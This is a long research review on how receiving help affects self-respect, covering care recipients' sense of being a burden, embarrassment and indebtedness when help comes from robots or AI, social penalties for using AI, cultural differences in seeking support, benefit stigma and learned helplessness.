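Self-perceived burden is a care recipient's belief that they are a physical, emotional, social or financial load on their caregivers. For *Care recipient self-perceived burden* (2024), Kuharic, Sharp and colleagues interviewed 19 Americans, most of whom had a chronic illness. One man said he was constantly begging his family for money.

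A 2007 review by McPherson, Wilson and Murray found that between 19 and 65 percent of terminally ill patients said that feeling like a burden was a significant problem. *Exploring the anxiety, depression and perceived burden in advanced cancer* (Valentino, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 190 Brazilian patients with incurable cancer, and the relatives who cared for them, held every three months for up to a year. Patients said they felt like a burden in 32.6 percent of their interviews.

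These patients were also more distressed. At the first interview, their anxiety scores averaged 8.0, compared with 4.5 for the other patients. A score of 8 suggests that a person may need help for anxiety. McPherson and colleagues report links between feeling like a burden and both suffering and a lost sense of dignity, and *How palliative care patients’ feelings of being a burden to others* adds hopelessness and suicidal thoughts. None of this shows whether the distress led to the feeling of being a burden or resulted from it.

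### What carers say

Carers rarely describe the person they look after as a burden, and only one of the 190 carers in the Brazilian study ever did. But the question was blunt ("Is caring for the patient, your loved one, a burden for you?"), and few people would want to say yes. In the first interview, 40.5 percent of the carers were anxious, compared with 31.5 percent of the patients. Many patients may have been right that their relatives were under strain, even if the relatives did not resent it.

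In the Dutch study *Burden for family carers at the end of life*, two thirds of family carers said their burden was fairly heavy or worse in the month before the patient's death, yet three quarters did not consider it a problem. Many explained that their partner or parent had once cared for them. The burden became a problem when the care and broken nights went on for a long time with no end in sight.

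Patients cannot be sure what their carers think, and reassurance may not convince them, since they would expect a kind person to offer it whether or not it was true. *Self-perceived Burden for People with Life-threatening Illness*, a review of nine interview studies with 219 patients, concludes that feeling like a burden grows out of this uncertainty and the fear that the burden on carers will increase. Some patients respond by giving up things they want, which can make them suffer more. According to McPherson and colleagues, feeling like a burden also affects where people want to be cared for at the end of their lives and whether they accept treatment. A woman may ask to go into a hospice only so that her husband can get some sleep.

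### Concerns at the end of life

Oregon lets terminally ill adults end their lives with doctor-prescribed medication, and it publishes the concerns they had. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) covers 400 people who died this way in 2025.

| Concern | Share of the 400 people |
|---|---|
| Losing autonomy | 89.0% |
| Less able to do things that made life enjoyable | 89.0% |
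| Loss of dignity | 65.0% |
| Losing control of bodily functions | 53.0% |
| Being a burden on family, friends or caregivers | 39.8% |
| Poor pain control, or worry about it | 37.0% |
| Cost of treatment | 6.0% |

Doctors record these concerns based on what patients tell them or what they infer. A doctor can tick several concerns for the same person, and the form does not record which mattered most. The figures cover only about 1 percent of deaths in Oregon, and these patients were mostly white and often well educated. Still, losing autonomy came up more than twice as often as being a burden, so relieving the family would leave many of these patients still concerned about losing autonomy.

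Feeling like a burden can involve a loss of worth or concern for other people. A man who has always provided for his family may believe that he now only takes from them. A mother who worries that her daughter has given up her job to nurse her may have no doubts about her own worth. *A bioethical perspective on the meanings behind a wish to hasten death* (Borges, Hernández-Marrero and Martins Pereira, 2024) reviews 26 studies. One of them, based on interviews with seven cancer patients, found nine meanings of the wish to hasten death, including altruism, keeping a last form of control and trying not to be abandoned by the family.

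These motives call for different responses. Praising the mother would not address her worry, which is about her daughter's job. Arranging daytime help might, but the same offer could confirm the man's belief that his family would be better off without him. Borges and colleagues also cite evidence that many patients who speak of wanting to die sooner mainly want the people caring for them to listen and talk openly about it. So a doctor who hears a patient call himself a burden should ask what he means before trying to solve the problem.

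### Ways to reduce the debt

Researchers have tested the chance to repay more directly than any other remedy, though mostly with students and small favours. Greenberg's experiment suggests that this chance makes people more willing to ask for help, and the betting game suggests that they like a helper who lets them return what they received, but not one who demands more. Neither study shows that being able to repay protects self-respect. The return also has to be something the person can manage. A bedridden man might teach his carer a recipe or help her son with his English homework. If the carer needs neither, he may notice that she is only humouring him. And if people have to give something back to keep getting help, some will be unable to do so.

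People who cannot repay their helper may be able to help somebody else. Fyrand calls this stepwise reciprocity. For example, a woman recovering from a stroke could telephone patients who have just had one. The studies in Fyrand's review observed relationships that people already had, so they cannot show whether people's mental health would improve if they were given someone to help. In the Nairobi trial, a message about supporting others reduced stigma, but the trial did not test whether helping others would do so too.

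Insurance lets people pay before they need help. Mauss defended the social insurance of his day as something society owed workers in return for their labour. Contributions may partly explain why Social Security carries less stigma than means-tested programs, but being able to pay into the fund first did not make people in Abidjan more willing to apply. Insurance based on contributions also does little for a woman born with a disability that prevents her from working, unless the scheme counts her as a member anyway.

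Paying a carer replaces a favour with a wage. This should reduce guilt about a relative's lost time, and a disabled person who directs a paid assistant may feel more like an employer than a debtor. The evaluations of personal budgets described earlier did not report whether people felt less indebted or less of a burden. Nurses told Vos and colleagues that better-off families often turned to professionals, but older people also described feeling dependent and stressed when new helpers entered their lives. A wage does not cover everything, either. If the carer stays late to calm a frightened client, he may feel that he owes her something again. (Whether people feel that they owe a machine anything is a question for the next section.)

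If the family pays the wage, a patient may worry about his daughter's savings instead of her time. Public funding would avoid this, and paid help need not replace all of the family's care. The Dutch carers found sleepless nights with no end in sight hardest to bear. A paid nurse on some nights, for a period agreed in advance, might therefore relieve the daughter most, and she could still care for her father during the day.

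## Choosing between a person and a machine as the helper

A daughter who nurses her father at night loses sleep, and he knows it. A machine would lose no sleep and would not think less of him for needing help. If help hurts mainly because another person gives it and sees that it is needed, people should mind it much less from a machine. But if it hurts because they could not manage alone, changing the helper will make little difference.

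### Asking when nobody is watching

Shapiro (1978), in *Help Seeking*, told participants that they were doing badly at judging how neurotic other people were, and let them consult guidelines for help. Shapiro separately varied whether others could see their performance and whether others could see them look for help. Participants were most likely to consult the guidelines when their performance was public and looking for help was private. Because the help came from guidelines rather than a person, the audience must have deterred them from looking for help in public.

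In 1988 the psychologists Stuart Karabenick and John Knapp compared students' willingness to seek help from a person and from a computer. They concluded that privacy makes students more willing to ask for help when they expect to fail. In another study that year, they found that students who struggled most sought less help than those who struggled moderately, so a private source of help might matter most to people with the greatest need.

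Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) invited 239 adults to a simulated clinic appointment with a virtual interviewer, an animated figure on a screen. They told some participants that they were talking only to a computer and others that a person was involved, as Hatmaker describes in *Study shows you’re more honest with a virtual doctor*. Those who believed they were talking only to a computer were more open and less afraid of revealing things about themselves, according to Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* Everyone spoke to a virtual figure, so the belief that a person was involved seems to have made the difference.

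People do not always disclose more when they fear judgment less. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* cites a study in which people feared judgment less with a chatbot than with a human but trusted the human more, and reported telling both equally intimate things.

Holthöwer and van Doorn (2022), in *Robots do not judge*, tested whether robots reduce embarrassment when people have to ask for something. They had 98 students collect a free product by naming it aloud to either a robot or a human assistant, whichever the student chose. Of those who had to ask for the product they found most embarrassing, such as haemorrhoid cream or a sex toy, 75 percent chose the robot, compared with 32 percent of those who asked for the product that embarrassed them least, such as hand cream. The human assistant had instructions to speak in a monotone and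 keep a neutral face, so more students might have chosen a kinder person.

In another of their experiments, 407 people imagined collecting antibiotics from a pharmacy. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7.

| Medicine and who serves it | Felt judged | Would get it there |
|---|---|---|
| For a sexually transmitted disease, from a human | 4.10 | 5.15 |
| For a sexually transmitted disease, from a robot | 2.77 | 5.48 |
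| For an ear infection, from a human | 2.10 | 5.94 |
| For an ear infection, from a robot | 2.21 | 5.24 |

The robot made people feel much less judged about the embarrassing medicine, but only slightly more willing to collect it. When they had nothing to be embarrassed about, they preferred the human by a wider margin.

Holthöwer and van Doorn also showed adverts to 11,815 Facebook users. An advert for advice on being overweight drew clicks 1.26 percent of the time when it featured a robot and 0.74 percent when it featured a human. The robot also did slightly better in a fitness advert, though that difference could be due to chance. So embarrassment may not explain all of the robot's advantage.

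*Embarrassment in consumer help-seeking* describes embarrassment as a reaction to fairly trivial incidents, mostly in public, whereas people can feel shame when they are alone. A robot at a pharmacy counter can reduce embarrassment by replacing a person who might judge the customer, but a man who is ashamed that he can no longer wash himself may feel just as ashamed when a robot helps him.

### Whether humanlike design brings the judgment back

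People may feel less embarrassed with robots because they don't think robots form opinions. *Service robots, agency and embarrassing service encounters* drew this explanation from interviews and then examined it in two experiments. If the explanation is right, people should feel more embarrassed with a machine that seems more like a person.

Holthöwer and van Doorn repeated the pharmacy experiment with 703 people, who saw either a lifelike robot or a plainly mechanical one. When the medicine was embarrassing, people felt more judged by the lifelike robot (2.87 versus 2.34) and were less willing to collect the medicine from it. But 2.87 is far below the 4.10 people in the earlier experiment reported with a human. Participants rated the lifelike robot as barely more humanlike than the mechanical one, at 2.52 and 2.34 out of 7, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a machine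 that passed for a person.

*Embarrassment in HRI* found no significant difference in embarrassment between a robot with a human face and one with a cartoon face. All these experiments varied how a robot looked. An AI system that speaks fluently and remembers last week's mistakes might seem to have opinions even without a face.

### Whether people feel they owe a machine

A machine should also cause less indebtedness, since it gives up no sleep or money to help and expects no favour in return. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zhai and Qu in which asking AI instead of colleagues made employees feel less indebted and more autonomous, and led them to ask AI for more help later. One man interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) said that when he asks other people for help, "I feel embarrassed, like I owe them a favor", but he doesn't feel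 this with AI.

In some settings, people worry more about bothering a helper than about being judged. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), some people who got stuck on a practical task waited more than three minutes before asking for help. Thirteen participants mentioned fearing that they would bother others, and seven mentioned fearing judgment. Twenty said they would be comfortable asking a robot, compared with eight for a human.

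*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. A third feared that people would judge them, and 26 percent did not want to burden anyone. The survey did not cover people who called a friend instead, so it cannot show how many people in crisis prefer a machine. One participant, who runs a support group, found human connection harder but more rewarding.

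Making a machine seem human may bring back some of the feelings that follow a favour. The University Network's *Why We Feel Grateful Toward AI and Nature* reports that people feel more grateful to AI if they think it has humanlike intentions. But people can feel grateful without feeling guilty, and they can thank a machine without believing it went to any trouble. They may also feel indebted to someone other than the machine. If a son buys his mother a care robot, for example, she may feel guilty about what he spent.

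In interviews by Smarr and colleagues, which Holthöwer and van Doorn summarize, older people preferred a robot for housework and medication reminders but a person for shaving, walking and getting dressed. Their preference for a person in intimate care is surprising, because such care combines embarrassment with the fear of being a burden and so seems an obvious use for a robot. They may have wanted company, or not trusted a robot to shave them. These were opinions about robots in general, and someone who has needed help with washing for five years might answer differently.

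Holthöwer and van Doorn suggest that robots could relieve old people of shame and the feeling of being a burden. But the average age of participants in their laboratory and online experiments was under 28, and none of the experiments involved undressing or washing anyone. A disabled person who already directs human assistants might see a robot as one more tool under their control, or might miss the assistants' company, so a care agency would have to ask.

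### What other people think of those who use AI

People who get help from a machine avoid being judged by a human helper, but others may judge them for using it. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. In one, 1,215 participants read about employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. Participants rated those helped by AI as lazier, less competent and less independent than the other two groups. In another, 497 people imagined using AI or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected to be judged this way and were less willing to tell anyone what they had used.

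The penalty depends on who is judging and what the task is. When 1,718 people acted as hiring managers, those who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who did not use it either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. The penalty may therefore shrink as more people use AI. It disappeared for digital tasks that clearly suited AI. In *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), Reif said that participants were giving first impressions of strangers, and that a colleague known for hard work might be penalized less.

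Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) found a similar penalty in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* when they showed reviewers identical computer code and told some of them that the engineer had used AI. Those reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9 percent lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, people object more to AI in social tasks than in technical ones, because they take it as a sign that the user cares less.

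People could avoid this judgment by hiding their use of the machine, but doing so may isolate them from their colleagues. Chow and colleagues asked 248 office workers to imagine doing tasks with or without AI, and then rate how likely they were to ask a colleague for help. Using AI lowered this rating by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.41 points when the task was to think up ideas. But people who used AI in a workspace that colleagues could see were 0.31 points more willing to ask than people who used it privately. Some explained that colleagues would already know what they had tried. A worker who asks for less help may also give her colleagues fewer chances to return her favours.

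### Feeling less capable without an audience

People can react badly to a machine's help for reasons other than fear of judgment. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), Harari and Amir asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a presentation with help from either ChatGPT or a colleague. The workers rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". Among those who imagined asking for the help, ChatGPT was about half a standard deviation more threatening than the colleague. Harari and Amir think this is because people expect to return a colleague's favour, which keeps the two on equal terms. Perhaps a few participants were also thinking about losing their jobs.

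Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help, whether it came from ChatGPT or the colleague. In a second experiment, with 571 workers, an AI assistant that asked permission to help was as threatening as one that sent a finished draft without asking. This does not rule out the routine offers recommended earlier, because those go to everyone, while someone who gets an offer in the middle of a task may think it was sent because the work is going badly.

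People might also feel less capable because they compare themselves with the machine. The old experiments on similar helpers suggest that this should hurt less than comparison with a colleague. People still play chess with pride even though computers beat every grandmaster. However, Harari and Amir cite a study by Diebel and colleagues (2024) in which unrequested AI help lowered people's self-esteem about their competence, particularly when the AI seemed very knowledgeable. People may have compared themselves with the AI, or they may have assumed that such a knowledgeable system must have had a good reason to step in.

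A third possibility is that people feel less capable because they did not do the work. Penn State reports that, in a study of about 270 professionals, copying and pasting AI answers could make people doubt their skills and find their work meaningless. Fiona Draxler and colleagues (2024) found that people did not feel they owned texts an AI had written for them, but felt more ownership when they had more influence over the writing. Unlike the baker whose brother secretly paid her customers, the people in both studies knew how much of the work was their own.

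FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* describes a global survey in which 71 percent of employees said regular AI use had made them more self-sufficient, and 62 percent said it had made them more confident in making decisions alone. They may have been using AI to answer questions while still doing the work themselves. They may also be wrong about how well they would manage without it.

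Confidence is a poor guide to skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) let Turkish high school students practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot and then tested them without it. The students scored 17 percent worse than those who had never had the chatbot, but did not think they had learned less. A version designed to give hints largely avoided the loss. The professionals who pasted in AI answers doubted their skills, but their doubt is not evidence that they had lost them. Losing a skill also does not always threaten self-respect, just as being unable to repair a boiler does not.

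### Separating the three costs

Suppose a man has to give a speech at his daughter's wedding and his brother offers to write it. The table shows how three changes to this situation would probably affect how much accepting the help hurts his self-respect.

| Change | Being judged | Comparing himself with the helper | Not having done it himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes the speech in private | Less | Probably less, because the chatbot is not his peer | The same |
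| The guests then find out | More | The same | The same |
| The chatbot asks him questions and he writes the speech | Less, even if guests find out | Little change | Much less |

The evidence is weakest for the second column and strongest for the first, where several experiments changed only who people thought was watching or serving them. To learn whether people feel flat because they compare themselves with the machine or because they didn't do the work, researchers would have to vary how capable the machine seems and how much of the task it does, independently of each other. If the man felt equally flat after reading out a speech by a brilliant chatbot and one by a mediocre chatbot, comparison would not be the main reason.

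A machine is therefore most useful where embarrassment keeps people from getting something they need, such as a medicine or an answer to a basic question. It should look like a machine, wait for people to ask, and leave them the parts of a task they want to do themselves. An agency should also keep a person available. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people expected humans to be more judgmental than AI but also more supportive. Someone who chooses a robot for help with a rash may want a nurse the next day, when the test results arrive.

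## Adjusting for culture

Many of the experiments described so far used students in the United States or Israel, so a provider in Seoul or Kampala has to decide which results to rely on. Psychologists often call Western cultures independent and East Asian cultures interdependent, because people in East Asia tend to see themselves as members of families and groups. Studies of students have found that those from interdependent cultures ask for help less readily, though one might expect them to ask more readily.

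### Why some people don't ask

In *Culture and Social Support: Who Seeks It and Why?*, Taylor, Sherman and colleagues (2004) asked European American students in California and Korean students in Seoul what they did to relieve stress. Talking to or being with other people was mentioned by 57 percent of the Americans and 39 percent of the Koreans. In another study, students of Asian background in California reported less family help with recent problems than European American students did. Within this group, those born in the United States reported more family help than immigrants and visiting students, perhaps because they had adopted American habits or because their parents were better placed to help.

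*Culture and Social Support* (Kim, Sherman and Taylor, 2008), a review of this research, compares three explanations for why Asian Americans seek less support than European Americans. They might not need to ask, because people close to them help without being asked. They might believe more strongly that people should solve their own problems. Or they might worry that asking would harm their relationships, for example by burdening a friend or losing the friend's respect. Asian American students agreed with all three kinds of statement more than European Americans did, but only the worry about relationships accounted for the difference in how much support they sought.

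The explanations are harder to separate than this suggests. In the 2004 data, students who worried more about their relationships also tended to say they should solve their problems alone, so pride in coping may have played some part.

Experiments give better evidence. In *Pursuit of Comfort and Pursuit of Harmony* (Kim, Sherman and colleagues, 2006), students wrote about a goal of their own, of a group they felt close to or of some other group. Asian Americans were less willing to seek support after writing about the group they felt close to, while the topic made no difference for European Americans.

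Kim, Sherman and Taylor also describe a study that filmed couples with a hidden camera while one partner prepared a speech and the other did a puzzle. Asian Americans asked for more help when their partner's puzzle was easy than when it was hard. European Americans asked equally often in both cases. Asian Americans thus seem to have paid more attention to how much their request would burden the helper. If so, they might find it especially easy to ask a machine for help, because they would not be keeping it from anything more important, but these studies did not test that.

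### Support without discussing the problem

Kim and her co-authors distinguish explicit support from implicit support. Explicit support is help that people seek for a particular problem, such as advice or comfort. Implicit support is the comfort people get from thinking about or being with those they are close to, without discussing the problem. A man who has lost his job gets implicit support if he enjoys dinner with his brothers and never mentions the job. Unlike invisible support, this doesn't require anyone to help him secretly.

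In *Cultural Differences in the Impact of Social Support*, Taylor, Welch and colleagues (2007) gave 81 students a stressful test. The students counted backwards from 2,083 in steps of 13 while an experimenter urged them to go faster, and then gave a speech. Just before the test, some wrote about a group they were close to (implicit support), some wrote a letter asking someone close to them for advice and support (explicit support), and others wrote about campus landmarks. The table shows how much distress and cortisol rose, with higher numbers meaning larger increases.

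| Students and what they wrote | Distress | Cortisol |
|---|---|---|
| Asian background, close group | −0.28 | −0.13 |
| Asian background, letter asking for help | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Asian background, landmarks | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| European American, close group | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| European American, letter asking for help | −0.44 | 0.15 |
| European American, landmarks | 0.16 | −0.05 |

Students of Asian background reacted worst after writing the letter. Those who wrote about a close group did about as well as those who wrote about landmarks, so thinking about the group had no measurable benefit. Among European Americans, cortisol rose significantly more after writing about a close group than after writing about landmarks. The letter appeared to calm them, but that effect could be due to chance. The experiment therefore suggests that an unsuitable kind of support can add to stress, but does not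 show that a suitable kind reduces it. Even the added stress needs confirmation, because each condition had only about 14 students and there was no effect on heart rate or blood pressure. The students also only imagined support rather than receiving it.

In a diary study described in Kim, Sherman and Taylor's review, Korean and European American students recorded the most stressful event of each day for a week. In both groups, talking to more people about the event was associated with greater satisfaction that day. But the Koreans who talked about it also felt more regret and shame, while the European Americans did not. A provider who asked the Koreans only whether talking had helped would not have learned about their regret and shame.

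The Koreans in the diary study used implicit support more than the Americans did. But in the 2004 study, Koreans mentioned support less often even though simply being with friends or family counted as support. So it is unclear how much implicit support makes up for the help people don't ask for.

### Gifts that have to be returned

People also differ in how strongly an offer makes them think of repayment. In 2011 Hao Shen, Fang Wan and Robert Wyer reported five experiments on small gifts from casual acquaintances. Asians were more likely than North Americans to refuse the gift, because they did not want to owe a favour in return. North Americans were more likely to base their decision on whether they liked the gift.

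People can feel indebted even to close friends. Park, Chen and Kim (2021), in *“Right” Gift-Price Effect*, found that people felt indebted when a gift cost more than they had expected and thought the giver inconsiderate when it cost less. As a result, they most appreciated gifts that cost about what they had expected. This pattern was more likely among Asians than North Americans, and among close friends than distant ones.

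North Americans do repay gifts, sometimes generously. *Culture and Patterns of Reciprocity* reports an experiment in which Americans who exchanged gifts gave back more and more over time, while Singaporeans returned about what they had received. Perhaps Americans think less about repayment when they accept a gift than they do afterward. Before a home-care agency asks volunteers to bring small presents on a first visit, it should find out whether clients will feel they have to buy something in return.

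### Poverty and shame in seven countries

Someone can refuse a gift out of politeness without being ashamed of needing it. For *Poverty in Global Perspective*, Walker, Kyomuhendo and colleagues (2013) interviewed poor people in Uganda, India, Pakistan, China, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Norway to find out whether poverty is shameful everywhere. They found shame in all seven countries, and it led people to avoid others, pretend that nothing was wrong or loathe themselves.

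*The Experience of Poverty and Shame in Diverse Cultural Settings* (Walker, 2012) covers about 30 adults in each country. Some of the Ugandans lived in grass-thatched huts without clean water, while most of the Norwegians lived in well-equipped flats. Yet parents in every country were ashamed when they could not provide for their children. In most countries, people thought public services made their shame worse, either because they had to admit to being poor or because of how staff treated them.

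India was a possible exception. The government keeps a list of households below the poverty line, and those on it can get various benefits. So many wealthy landowners had got onto the list through corruption that poor people were proud to see their own names beside the landowners' names. This fits the American evidence that people hide a benefit less when their neighbours receive it too.

The interviews could have missed other differences because the researchers were looking for shame from the start. Kyomuhendo and Mwiine (2011) say in the Ugandan report, *Needy and vulnerable but poverty is not my identity*, that they wanted to learn how people coped with "the associated shame and/or stigma". Of the 30 Ugandan adults, 26 felt that others did not regard them as people of worth. One mother of eight was ashamed of her family's poverty but said that whether people respected her was her husband's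 problem, since he was the head of the family. A more open question might have produced more answers like hers.

The groups were also hard to compare. Those in Beijing were mostly former employees of state factories and tended to be older than the rest, more than half of those in Seoul were single parents, and all the Norwegians were unemployed. Walker adds that because only people in poverty were interviewed, the study would have missed anyone whom shame had driven to escape it. The study also did not measure shame on a common scale, so similar stories do not show that shame was equally strong everywhere.

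The interviews also don't show that aid causes the shame. A Ugandan man called Kato felt respected as long as nobody openly despised him. Then he asked a neighbour for salt and was rudely refused. He felt worthless, but he might have felt differently if the neighbour had given him the salt.

### Older people who don't claim in Hong Kong

Hong Kong offers older people several benefits with different limits on what claimants may own, so researchers can compare strict and lenient means tests in the same place. *To Claim or Not to Claim* (Kühner and Chou, 2023) surveyed 3,299 people aged 65 or over who were eligible for one of three benefits. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that people should feel ashamed, embarrassed or similar about claiming that benefit.

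| Benefit | Asset limit (HK$) | Did not claim | Shame rating, non-claimants | Shame rating, claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Old Age Living Allowance | 374,000 | 14% | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Higher Old Age Living Allowance | 163,000 | 11% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Comprehensive Social Security Assistance | 51,000 | 13% | 4.7 | 2.4 |

After Kühner and Chou adjusted for other differences between participants, shame was linked to not claiming the two stricter benefits but not the most lenient one. The time and trouble of applying were more strongly linked to not claiming, and this held for each of the three benefits. This resembles the French and American evidence, but the link with trouble may be partly circular. One of the statements used to measure trouble was that applying is "not worth the hassle", and people who haven't applied are likely to agree with that whatever their real reason.

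The higher allowance had the fewest non-claimants, even though its test was stricter than the one for the normal allowance. When the government introduced it in 2018, officials checked their records and automatically moved people who seemed to qualify from the normal allowance, unless they declined. This supports paying people without an application when an office already knows who qualifies. But these people had already claimed one benefit, so the method might work less well for those who have never claimed anything.

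### Where depending on others is expected

Until 2017, relatives of an older person who applied for the strictest of these benefits had to declare that they gave the applicant no financial support. People called this declaration the "bad son statement". A mother might have lived on her son's money without embarrassment, since children are expected to support their parents, but refused to let him sign a form saying he had failed her.

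In a 2010 survey, 57 percent of eligible older people received this benefit, compared with 87 percent in Kühner and Chou's survey ten years later. Ending the statement may explain some of the increase, but eligible people rated its effect on their decision as moderate, and the link with claiming was not significant after adjusting for stigma.

The Japanese psychiatrist Takeo Doi made a similar kind of dependence, called *amae*, famous in *The Anatomy of Dependence* (1971). *Amae* is the wish to rely on another person's indulgence, and Doi described it as a normal part of close relationships in Japan. He recalled visiting an American who asked whether he was hungry and offered him ice cream. Doi was hungry but said no, hoping his host would insist, and his host did not. The offer would have suited an American guest, but Doi wanted his host to see that he was hungry without his having to say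 so.

Cultural approval of dependence seems to change the harm it does rather than remove it. Walker found that help from relatives put pressure on poor people to reciprocate and sometimes made them feel dependent. In India, Pakistan and China, detailed rules about who should care for which older relatives meant that people too poor to do their part risked rejection by the family. A widow whose sons can support her may feel no shame. If they are too poor, she may be ashamed for them as well as for herself. If she has no children, she has nobody to depend on under this custom.

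This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies compared the self-respect of parents supported by their children with that of similar parents supported by the state. But it gives a provider reason to be careful about replacing family care. If paid carers take over everything, the parent may feel less of a burden, but the neighbours may conclude that her children have abandoned her. An agency could ask the family which tasks they want to keep.

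### What this means for claims about human nature

Under the threat-to-self-esteem model, help hurts mainly because of what it implies about the recipient. The Asian American students seem to have been deterred more by how asking might affect other people and their relationships with them. They may still think less of themselves after asking, if they expect themselves to be considerate, but reassuring them that they are competent would not address that concern. The model can fit this result, as it can most results, but researchers who had tested only European Americans might never have looked for it.

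Studies in very different places support some of these results. Parents were ashamed of failing to provide for their children in all seven countries, poor people in both Abidjan and New York were less open about benefits when others could see, and students in the United States, Sweden and Japan all preferred a giver who let them return the same amount. The findings on which helpers people compare themselves with, and on whether proud people suffer more, come mainly from small American and Israeli experiments. The studies of Jewish helpers and Arab students also took place during a particular conflict. Until someone repeats these experiments elsewhere, a designer should treat their findings as possibilities to check.

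Research on Asian Americans fills only part of the gap, since most of it also tested students. It also doesn't justify using a person's background to guess what they want. Suppose someone used the 2004 results to guess that every European American would mention other people as a way to relieve stress and that no Korean would. They would be right about 59 percent of the students, compared with 50 percent by tossing a coin.

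### Asking local people before the launch

A better method is to ask people who might use a scheme how others like them would react. This worked well in the Nairobi trial, and it also spares people from admitting what would embarrass them.

Suppose a city wants to offer home help to older immigrants from Korea. It could let them phone when they need something, send a worker to everyone over 75, or provide help through a club they already attend. To choose, staff could describe these options in Korean to about 30 older residents, one at a time, and ask how many of their neighbours would accept each one, who would be embarrassed, and what the neighbours' children would think. David Sherman similarly argues in UC Santa Barbara's *Research Shows Asian Americans Less Likely to Seek Social Support* for designing services around people's norms instead of urging people to use existing ones.

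The city should write down the predictions and test them, because the residents who agree to talk may be unusually confident or well connected. It could try the two most promising options in randomly chosen neighbourhoods and count how many people accept help. After a few months, interviewers from outside the scheme could ask recipients in private whether they feel ashamed, indebted or worried about their families' reputation. The city shouldn't just wait for complaints, because Kim, Sherman and Taylor warn that supervisors may mistake silence for contentment.

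If people accept the visits but feel indebted, the city might keep them and look for something recipients can do in return. If few accept, it can try the other option before spending more. When the recipients' children reach old age, the city should ask them separately what they prefer, because those who grew up in California may prefer to telephone.

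## Checking whether support makes people passive

Some people accept support without shame but stop trying to do things for themselves, as critics of welfare have long feared. This matters for self-respect because people who stop trying may come to believe that they could not succeed. The psychological theory of learned helplessness seems to support the critics' fear, although it came from experiments with electric shocks and noise rather than gifts.

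### Noise that nobody could stop

In the 1960s Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks. Some dogs could end the shocks by pressing a panel, while others received identical shocks they could not stop. Later, all the dogs could escape new shocks by jumping over a low barrier. Those that had been able to end the earlier shocks soon learned to jump, but many of the others did not.

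*Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man* (Hiroto and Seligman, 1975) reports four small experiments with 96 American students. In one of them, students heard an unpleasant tone 45 times. Eight students could stop it by pressing a button four times. Another eight also tried to stop it, but their button did nothing, and each heard the tone for as long as a partner whose button worked. The last eight only listened. All 24 then had to work out that sliding a knob across a box would stop a new series of tones.

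The students whose button had done nothing failed more often than either of the other groups. Everyone had heard the same noise, so the noise could not explain the difference. In another experiment, a useless button also made students worse at anagrams such as IARDT ("triad"), so the effect could spread to a different kind of task. Unsolvable puzzles had similar effects, although students did clearly worse at anagrams only after Hiroto and Seligman increased the number of puzzles from three to four.

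The researchers concluded that the students had come to expect their actions to make no difference. But students in every group reported trying equally hard. Students given a useless button or unsolvable puzzles tended to think that neither they nor anyone else could solve the problem.

It seems to matter which of these explanations people believe. In *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976), depressed students who had failed at unsolvable puzzles did much better at anagrams afterwards if they blamed the puzzles rather than their own incompetence. A man who has been turned down for 50 jobs may therefore keep applying for longer if he blames the closure of the local factory than if he thinks he is unemployable.

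These experiments had very few people in each group, and students did both tasks as part of the same experiment. Hiroto and Seligman said they did not know whether the effect lasted outside the laboratory. Cole and Coyne (1977) and Tiggemann and Winefield (1978) found that the effect did not carry over when the second task appeared to belong to a different experiment. How someone behaves after a few minutes of failure in one place may therefore be a poor guide to how they will behave elsewhere.

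### Why the theory was reversed

In 2016 Maier and Seligman said that their original theory was backward. They now argued that passivity is an animal's default response to prolonged bad events, and that the animal has to learn that it has control.

In *From helplessness to controllability*, Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) explain how shocks make rats passive. A long series of shocks strongly activates brainstem cells that release serotonin, which makes rats more fearful and less likely to escape. If a rat discovers that turning a wheel stops the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this control and reduces the activity of those cells. Having had control once also protects the rat when it later gets shocks it cannot stop. The new theory explains why the passivity usually lasted only two or three days, which is hard to explain if the animals had learned that they were generally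 powerless. Most of this research used male rats, so it is a weaker guide to people.

The two theories make different predictions about support. In the original theory, any outcome that does not depend on action could cause helplessness, and Maier and Seligman predicted that food would do so if it arrived regardless of what an animal did. In the revised theory, passivity requires a prolonged bad event. A monthly pension is not a bad event, so the revised theory gives little reason to expect it to make people passive. Dealing with an office that repeatedly stops people's payments without explanation is much more like pressing the useless button.

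The revised theory does suggest another risk. Someone who has always had everything provided may have had little practice at controlling events, and so may cope badly when something goes wrong. This is only an inference from the experiments with rats, and it would not apply to people who get plenty of practice elsewhere.

### Rewards that nobody earned

In *Learned Helplessness* (1975), Benson and Kennelly gave students unsolvable problems and told some of them that every answer was right. These students did not become helpless, but students who heard that they were wrong did. This supports the revised theory, but Griffith (1977) objected that it was unfair to compare constant success with a mixture of success and failure. When Griffith gave both groups the same mixture and varied only whether students heard that their final solutions were right, both groups later did worse than students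 who had worked on solvable problems.

False praise may also confuse or annoy people who suspect their answers are wrong. These experiments are therefore a poor model of most benefits, such as pensions, which do not involve misleading people about their performance.

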